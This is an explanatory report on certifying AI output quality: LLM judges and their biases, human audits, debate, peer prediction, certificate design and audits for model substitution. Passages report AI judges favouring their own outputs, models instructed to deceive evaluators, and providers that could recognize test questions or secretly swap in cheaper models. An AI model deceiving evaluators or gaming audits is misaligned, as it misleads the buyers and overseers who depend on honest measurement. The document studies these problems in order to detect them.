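Consistent judges can still be biased. Qwen 3 8B nearly always gave the same verdict when asked again, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, but its verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge should pick the first answer half the time. Qwen's rate was 19 percentage points away from half. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and was 12.5 points away, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the first answer almost exactly half the time.

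A much smaller study, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), found that Llama-3-8B gave 97.3% of answers the same score three times in a row. The model's scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with people's, although the nine human raters agreed closely with one another.

All 21 judges showed almost no preference for longer answers, a bias that was a serious problem in studies from 2023. But Norman and colleagues used only one comparison prompt and switched off the models' reasoning, so judges might behave differently in other setups.

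Examples of marked answers in the prompt can also bias the judge. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge shown mostly accepted answers accepted far more answers than people did, which raised measured accuracy on one benchmark by 26.8 points. Showing mostly rejected answers had no comparable effect. A provider that writes the judge's prompt could therefore inflate its own score without changing its answers.

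### Judges that favour their own work

A judge may also favour its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested this on medical questions by comparing the rank a judge gave its own answer with the ranks other judges gave the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers were ranked first in fewer than 1% of judgements.

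Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. The paper therefore describes the bias as a judge's affinity for its own output, which doesn't require the judge to identify the author.

A judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. It may also prefer its own wrong answer simply because the question is too hard for it, in which case it might equally accept another model's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answers with how often it favours wrong answers from a similarly capable model, and counts only the difference as self-preference.

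Evidence that judges favour related models is more mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that judges were slightly more lenient towards models from their own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than the other judges were.

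Because the results vary so much, a certifier can't apply a standard correction for family bias. It can exclude judges from the same family as any system in the test, but that may not be enough. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that found judges also favour models that function similarly to them.

### Why more judges add little

Using several judges from different companies should help if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

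The design effect, which measures how much information a test loses when its questions share a source, also applies to judges whose errors are correlated. The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives a design effect of 1 + 8 × 0.391, or about 4.1, so together they gave only as much information as about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed.

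Li, Yu and Li used the same kind of measure in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) and found that 32 judges were worth only about two independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

These figures may exaggerate the problem somewhat. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the judges' shared "errors" could be defensible readings.

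Some methods estimate each judge's reliability from the judges' votes alone. The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, starts by treating the majority verdict as the truth. It estimates each judge's error rates against that verdict, then recalculates the likely verdicts, giving more weight to judges who seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the results settle.

This works well if the judges' errors are independent, but it gives wrong results when they share errors. Suppose five judges mark 100 contract memos, 20 of which are confidently written but rest on a misread clause. (The contract figures in this section are invented.) Four judges approve those 20, and the fifth rejects them. The method will count 20 mistakes against the fifth judge and give that judge's votes less weight. The votes would be the same if the fifth judge had made those mistakes, so no calculation based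 on the votes alone can distinguish the two cases.

In Kohli's study, Dawid–Skene and a method that weighted judges by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when the methods could use the correct answers.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving each judge $k$ a sensitivity $\gamma_k$:

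$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers } a \text{ to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_k(\beta_a-\beta_b)}}.$$

A judge whose choices are close to random gets a sensitivity near zero and hardly affects the ranking. Weighting judges by sensitivity brought rankings closer to human preferences, especially when some judges were much noisier than others. But Xu and colleagues warn that a judge's sensitivity is relative to the model's learned ranking and does not measure objective correctness. If the judges all favor confident memos, they would still rank confident systems too high, and more votes would only narrow the interval around the wrong estimate.

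Correcting a judge's preference for long memos has the same problem as style control, because the longer memos may be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proposes checking this by collecting a few trusted labels or by showing the judge the same content presented in different ways.

Random human audits protect against errors that the judges share, which adding more judges can't do. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) simulated a panel in which all the judges failed together on about 8% of cases. Its estimates remained valid because they rely on randomly chosen human audits for their validity. The quality of the judges affects only how many audits the certifier needs.

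### How many human verdicts a judge can save

If a certifier needs human verdicts anyway, a judge is useful only to the extent that it reduces their number. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on this saving. When $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the trusted ones, the best unbiased method of combining random samples of both makes each trusted verdict worth at most

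$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

verdicts without the judge. If the judge agrees with the trusted verdicts no more often than the tested system succeeds at its task, $\rho^2$ cannot exceed 0.5. The judge can then at most halve the number of trusted verdicts needed, however many outputs it marks. Prediction-powered inference already achieves the best possible result in this setting.

The limit exists because a good system rarely fails. If 90% of a system's memos are good and the judge is wrong about 10% of all the memos, the judge makes as many mistakes as the system, so its verdicts can't pick out the system's failures very well. A judge that approved every memo would also agree with people 90% of the time, but would save no work.

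High agreement doesn't guarantee the right ranking either. Suppose a judge takes a test of yes-or-no questions and grades other systems against its own answers. If those systems correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some it gets wrong, the judge will count each extra correct answer as an error and rank the best system last.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit also doesn't apply if judging an answer is much easier than producing it, or if there is plenty of data to train a specialized judge. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a corrected judge has the biggest advantage over people alone when about half of the outputs are correct. Most systems that a buyer would consider certifying should be correct more often than that, so the advantage should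 be smaller.

### Debate and peer prediction

Judging without an answer key is hardest when the judge has less knowledge than the system it is judging. Debate is meant to help by having two models argue for different answers, so that each can point out the other's mistakes.

The results of using debate to help judges are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries and accounted for the judges' prior beliefs. People improved after reading the debates, but most AI judges did not improve as much. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance.

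*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helped on code and logic tasks if the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. Some judges instead treated the criticism as evidence in itself and did less checking. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so a certifier could skip later rounds of debate.

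In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the models worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. Collaboration beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges, but did slightly worse than debate with stronger judges. All three studies could count correct verdicts because their questions had known answers. If the question were whether to sign a contract, which has no known answer, a certifier could see that debate had changed the judge's verdict but not whether it had improved it.

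Peer prediction doesn't ask the judge which answer is right. Instead, it scores an answer by how much it helps a separate model, called the expert, to predict another system's answer:

$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{other answer} \mid \text{this answer}) - \log P(\text{other answer}).$$

If reading the first answer raises the probability the expert gives the second from 10% to 40%, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. If it lowers the probability to 5%, the score is −0.69. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often help others predict people's mistakes, while someone who doesn't understand it can't help them predict a better-informed answer.

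Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions. In one experiment, they told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive, then checked whether the scores could tell them apart. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction could still tell honest copies from deceptive ones when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger than the expert.

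These results are impressive for such weak experts, but they don't solve the certifier's problem. The mathematical guarantee is that honesty is each system's best strategy if the others are honest too, and it doesn't cover systems that collude. It also assumes either that everyone starts with the same beliefs or that the pool of systems and experts is large and varied. Systems that make the same honest mistake could still score well, because each one's answer could help the expert predict the others' answers. The scores are relative, so peer prediction might show that one provider's memos are better than another's, but not that 90% of a provider's memos are good.

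### Validating a judge for contract memos

Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before anyone relies on a judge: correcting its agreement for chance, swapping the order of the answers, repeating the judgements at least three times, testing it on at least two different kinds of benchmark, and looking for position bias even if the judge is consistent. The firm's certifier can build these checks into a procedure for its own memos.

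1. Fix the judge's model version, prompt, settings and marking scale. If the prompt contains examples, include equal numbers of good and bad memos, and check that different examples give similar results.
2. Choose a judge that is unrelated to the systems in the test, and remove the providers' names from the memos.
3. Draw a random sample of each provider's memos. Have lawyers mark them before they see the judge's verdicts, with at least two lawyers marking some of the same memos to show how often people agree.
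4. Run the judge three times on each memo, without letting it reuse stored responses. If it compares pairs, show both orders and count a reversed verdict as a tie.
5. Add memos with planted errors, as for human reviewers. Also test the judge on questions with known answers.
6. Report kappa and both error rates for each provider and type of contract. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that a judge's performance can be uneven across a test, which can bias the result.

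Suppose lawyers and a judge each mark 100 memos from two providers.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Memos the lawyers approve | 75 | 75 |
| Memos the judge approves | 78 | 92 |
| Good memos the judge rejects | 7 of 75 | 3 of 75 |
| Bad memos the judge approves | 10 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

The judge agrees with the lawyers on 160 of the 200 memos, or 80%, but its kappa is only 0.38. It also puts provider B 14 points ahead, although the lawyers approve the same number of memos from each provider. If the certifier had checked only overall agreement, it might have recommended provider B because of the judge's bias.

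The lawyers' 100 verdicts put provider B's approval rate at 75%, plus or minus 8.5 points. If the judge marked thousands more of B's memos and the certifier corrected for the judge's bias, the margin would shrink only to 8.2 points. For provider A, it would shrink to 7.2 points.

### Can a purpose-built judge support a grade?

A certifier might do better by training a judge specifically for this job. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) say that judges trained on examples of judging can outperform general models while being smaller and less prone to common biases. A certifier that owns its judge can also keep the version fixed, whereas a provider may update a general model without notice.

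However, training a judge may not improve it. In Girrbach and colleagues' tests, specialized judges did not outperform general ones. A judge trained on today's memos may also do worse on memos from next year's systems. If providers can query the judge, they can adjust their systems to score well with it, and its earlier test results will no longer apply.

A tested judge can still support a statistical grade, such as "lawyers approve 70% to 80% of these memos", if the certifier uses fresh human verdicts to correct for the judge's mistakes. The number of human verdicts needed depends on how many mistakes the judge makes compared with the tested system. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes a fifth as many mistakes as the system could reduce that number by up to a factor of ten. To estimate a 75% approval rate to within 3 points, the certifier would need about 800 verdicts from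 lawyers without a judge, but perhaps as few as 80 with this one.

For memos that are 75% good, that judge would have to agree with the lawyers 95% of the time. This may be possible when checking whether a memo states the liability cap correctly, because careful lawyers will nearly always agree on that. It is much less likely when judging the advice itself. GDPval's experts agreed with one another on only 71% of comparisons, and if the firm's lawyers disagree that often about memos, no judge can match each lawyer's verdict 95% of the time.

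## Issuing a certificate and keeping it current

The certifier has now tested both halves of the firm's contract review. The system gets 93% of renewal dates right, and three lawyers rated its advice on whether to sign at least as good as a colleague's 58% of the time. (The contract figures in this section are invented.) A manager who sees only "93%" and "58%" will probably read both as the share of correct answers. The certificate has to prevent that misreading and state when the manager should stop relying on it.

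### Two specimens

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators state the purpose and method of a test, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any relationship with the developer. A certificate also needs an expiry date, because buyers will keep using it for months after the test.

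| | Renewal dates | Advice on signing |
|---|---|---|
| System | ContractReader 4.2, build 1187, on the provider's servers, standard prompt, temperature zero | The same |
| Task | Return the next renewal date, or "none" | Write a memo advising the firm whether to sign |
| Population | The 6,000 supplier contracts in force on 1 December 2026 | Contracts that suppliers offered the firm in 2026 |
| Test date and sample | 8 December 2026; random draws of 240 unamended and 160 amended contracts | 9 December 2026; 200 contracts drawn at random |
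| Result | 93% correct overall; at least 90.5%, with 95% confidence | Three named lawyers rated 58% of the memos as good as a staff lawyer's or better (95% interval 51% to 65%, for these three lawyers only) |
| Marking errors | A recheck by other lawyers moved accuracy on amended contracts from 75% to 76% and changed nothing else | Not measurable without an accepted answer; when two lawyers marked the same memo, they agreed on 28 of 40 |
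| Not covered | Unchecked use on amended contracts, where accuracy is 76% (68% to 83%) | Whether following the advice pays off; what other lawyers would think |
| Expires | 30 June 2027, or on any change to the system, its prompt or the kind of contract | 31 March 2027, or on the same changes, or if the firm changes how much risk it accepts |
| Paid for by | The firm; the certifier does no other business with the provider | The same |

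A second certifier who drew a fresh sample of the same contracts and hired different lawyers should get close to 93% for the dates, but could get 40% for the advice even if neither certifier made a mistake.

The certificate describes how the certifier drew and marked the contracts but doesn't include them. ISED recommends holding back a large proportion of any test set to limit contamination. It also suggests giving different readers different amounts of detail. The firm's managers need only the table, while the provider needs examples of the errors to fix them.

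### Why certificates lapse

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort because long pauses had made the tool look frozen. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made the tool discard its earlier reasoning at every later step once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more, and one test later showed a 3% drop.

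Opus 4.6 kept the same name throughout that period. Anthropic had tested the word limit for several weeks and seen no harm, and its tests did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. The changes did not affect the company's API, which other firms use to build products on its models. A certificate for one product therefore can't be relied on for another that runs the same model.

The buyer can also invalidate a certificate. If staff at a new office upload each contract without its amendments, the system will get many of the renewal dates wrong, even though the provider has changed nothing.

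When a provider announces an update, the certifier can rerun the 400 test contracts and check which dates changed. Suppose 6 dates that were wrong are now right, and 20 that were right are now wrong. If overall accuracy were unchanged, about half of the 26 changes should have gone each way, so a split this uneven probably reflects a real decline. The provider has now received those contracts twice, so a new certificate needs new contracts. The certificate also has an expiry date because some changes are never announced.

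### When the model is not the one on the label

A provider can serve a cheaper substitute under the same model name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider might increase its margin by swapping in a smaller model, or a compressed version that stores the model's numbers less precisely. It might also reroute requests when its servers are busy, without intending to cheat anyone.

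Most of the evidence that sellers substitute one model for another comes from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three services that sell access to OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models without saying how they obtain it. It checked eight models at each service, and 11 of the 24 gave answers that looked more like a different model's than the advertised model's. In a trial where the true model was known, the identification method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions.

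The same audit supports checking identity and accuracy separately. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check, yet they scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service. In another case, a reseller's GPT-4o mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Qwen scores 43% on a science benchmark and the real GPT-4o mini scores 45%, so a test on those questions would probably have missed the swap.

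The obvious ways to identify a model don't work well. Asking a model its name reveals at best its family and developer, and a hidden instruction can change the reply. A provider could also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text by original models from text by their 8-bit compressed versions, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), however, showed that a 4-bit version of one very small model could be told apart from the original, although success depended on both the questions and the model.

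A harder case is a provider that substitutes a cheaper model for only one request in ten. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a study from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, look for this using nothing but the returned text. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each response would be if that model had written it:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

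Here $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$ (minus the logarithm of its probability), $H_t$ is the average surprise implied by the model's own probabilities at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the corresponding variance. Responses from the advertised model should score near zero. Another model's responses may contain words that the advertised model would rarely choose, which raises the score.

Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, which tends to shift all the scores together. The method therefore starts by finding the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero. It then raises an alarm if more than about five to eight in 200 responses still score above 3. The exact limit depends on the model and the type of request.

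Across 26 ordinary services offering two open-weight models, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The next test used simulated batches in which one in ten responses came from cheaper models. With 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

The method did worst at detecting the previous release of the same model. In one setting with long answers, it caught the older release at most 7% of the time, even when that release supplied a quarter of the responses. Services running 4-bit versions nearly always passed when answers were short. The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights, the numbers that define it, so an outsider can't use this method on a closed model such as Claude.

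Between 79% and 99% of audits flagged one service that added its own hidden instructions to every request. The service was running the right model, but a certifier would still want to know about the instructions, because a certificate covers only the prompt specified in it.

Providers could show which model they are running by using trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can verify the software inside them. Cai and colleagues consider these promising, but the method requires the provider's cooperation and suitable hardware. It also would not show how accurate the model is on the firm's contracts.

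### Hidden questions in live traffic

Hidden known-answer questions measure accuracy directly, whatever caused it to change. Sarantinos bases the "Graded Kilobyte" proposal of November 2026 on them. In it, an intermediary buys AI output from many sellers and resells it, so it can mix its own questions with customers' requests. A program writes each question from a private seed just before sending it. Sarantinos's company, Veltisto, is developing a commercial version and stands to gain if buyers decide they need one.

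Suppose a provider handles a million requests for renewal dates a day. Testing 0.05% of them gives 500 marked answers. If accuracy is normally 92%, the standard error of a day's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{500}} \approx 1.2 \text{ percentage points}.$$

A score of 88% is 4 points, or about 3.3 standard errors, below 92%, which would rarely happen by chance. The certifier might set the alarm at three standard errors, so it sounds when the system gets 441 or fewer of the 500 answers right. A system still at 92% would then cause a false alarm roughly once in 500 days. If accuracy fell to 88%, the alarm would have a 58% chance of sounding on the first day and an 82% chance of sounding within two days. A one-point fall is much harder to detect. An 80% chance of catching it with the same rule would require about 11,000 answers, or three weeks of pooled results.

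These numbers suit a large provider better than a single customer. If the firm sends 40 contracts a day, a rate of 0.05% gives it one hidden question every 50 days. The provider's total might not reveal a problem, because the provider could serve the firm a worse model with little effect on the total. The firm would do better to mix 20 contracts with known dates into its own requests each week, although 500 answers would then take almost six months.

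Sarantinos says sellers can't learn to recognize the hidden questions, but the paper is a proposal and reports no trial. Generated contracts may be too tidy to pass for real. Contracts from the firm's archive would be more convincing, as long as the firm uses each only once.

The firm also couldn't use the proposal's grades to find out how often a system reads renewal dates correctly. A grade of 100 represents the strongest public model's performance on a fixed basket of tasks, so the scale moves whenever a stronger model appears. A system could drop from 100 to 97 without misreading any more dates than before.

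None of this can directly monitor the advice on signing, because there is no stored answer to mark it against. Sarantinos accepts this for legal memos and proposes a purpose-built model judge, whose verdicts need checking against fresh human ones. The firm can monitor a few facts in each memo, such as the liability cap. A sudden fall in accuracy on dates would be a good reason for lawyers to reread some memos. But steady accuracy on dates doesn't mean the advice is unchanged. An instruction to write shorter answers, like the one in Claude Code, could halve the reasoning in a memo without changing any dates.

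### Who should certify

| Certifier | Conflict of interest | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Gains sales from a high score | Sees the model, the logs and every change | Low, since it already runs tests |
| Paid third party | Wants to be hired again | Usually sees only what customers see | High, but several buyers can share it |
| Public body | Sells nothing, but follows government priorities | Can test on secret data if providers submit their models | Taxpayers pay, and few tasks get tested |
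| Buyer | May want to defend its purchase or claim a penalty | Has the real contracts, but not the model | High, and the buyer pays alone |

The provider is best placed to notice a change but has the strongest reason not to publicize it. Anthropic did publish its mistakes, but only after users had complained for weeks.

A third party's independence depends on who pays it. One of Sarantinos's rules is that "Sellers never pay for their grade", and the intermediary instead earns the difference between the price it pays for answers and the price it charges. This removes one conflict of interest but creates another, because a business that earns money on every answer it resells has a reason to find those answers good enough. The proposal would also let AI labs run graders that cover their own models. Sarantinos expects competing graders to expose one another, but concedes that markets caught the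 credit-rating agencies' mistakes too late. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science expects that outside testers will often be short of money, and leaves open whether cheaper, less computing-intensive versions of tests count as good practice.

ISED thinks impartial bodies, including the government institutes in that network, are well placed to hold secret test sets. But public bodies choose tasks that matter to the public. A March overview from NIST (2026) lists tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, along with cyber, chemical and biological risks. NIST is unlikely to test renewal dates for one manufacturer.

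That leaves the buyer, which has the right contracts and the most to lose from an inflated score. But the buyer isn't neutral. If the provider owes a penalty whenever accuracy falls below 90%, the buyer gains from harsh marking, while the manager who chose the system gains from lenient marking. The answer key is also expensive. If two lawyers each spend 15 minutes on each of 400 contracts at €100 an hour, it costs €20,000. Ten firms could share a test for €2,000 each, but each would then contribute only 40 contracts, and the average could be 93% even if accuracy at one firm were only 75%.

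A sensible arrangement for renewal tests is that the firm pays and supplies the contracts, outside lawyers mark them without knowing which provider is being tested, and the provider can appeal. Between tests, the provider can run its own checks, as long as it must report every change it makes.

### Do buyers use quality information?

A certificate is useful only if buyers act on it. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market with 330 people recruited online. Each person made 30 yes-or-no decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 30 coins (about 10 US cents) for each correct result. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three,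 six or nine of the ten systems were bad.

Some groups saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy label that was high for all the good systems and a third of the bad ones, to imitate products that do well on benchmarks but fail in use. Another group, with nine bad systems, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified all the bad ones.

The accuracy label helped people choose a better AI system but didn't change how often they used AI. With three bad systems in the pool, people who saw the label earned 36 more coins per ten decisions than people who saw nothing, equivalent to 1.2 more correct results. With six bad systems the gain was 24 coins. With nine it was only 8, which could be due to chance. In that last pool, three of the four systems with a high label were bad.

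Full information raised earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions. People still handed over only 58% of their decisions, although they could see which system was right 90% of the time. The researchers suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. A system that is right 15% of the time on a yes-or-no question is far worse than a coin toss, so avoiding one helps buyers more here than it would in a real market. Prices were fixed and sellers couldn't react, whereas a real provider might tune its product to earn the label. Participants also knew how often the label was wrong, which buyers of real systems seldom do. A company's purchasing department may also treat a certificate differently from someone deciding alone for 10 cents.

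### What the law requires

The nearest legal equivalent to the first specimen is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. It requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and it requires providers to state that level and how they measured it in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum score, and for most high-risk uses the provider assesses its own compliance. Reviewing supplier contracts isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 or later. Buyers of systems on the list should check which date applies.

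Article 50 of the Act requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, as Erlei and colleagues note, but it does not require them to disclose how often the system is right. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for tests that are reproducible and whose results hold outside the laboratory, according to the International Network. These tests measure a model's risks, not the quality of its work for a customer.

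American guidance on testing is voluntary too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 on choosing, running and reporting benchmark tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework is also a draft, with comments due by October 2026. Neither requires a provider to publish an accuracy figure. Companies can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, but its auditors examine how an organization runs its AI work and don't check how many answers are correct. Medicine comes closest to certifying output quality, since the FDA reviews accuracy data for many AI diagnostic tools before companies can sell them.

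No general law or standard provides the certificate the firm wants for contract review, but the firm can give its own certificate legal force by writing it into the purchase agreement. The agreement would include the 90% requirement, a duty to report changes, a right to send hidden test contracts and a penalty for falling short. The firm can do the same for the liability caps quoted in the memos. A clause requiring "good advice" would need a named panel to decide what counts as good, and both sides would have to agree in advance to accept its verdict.
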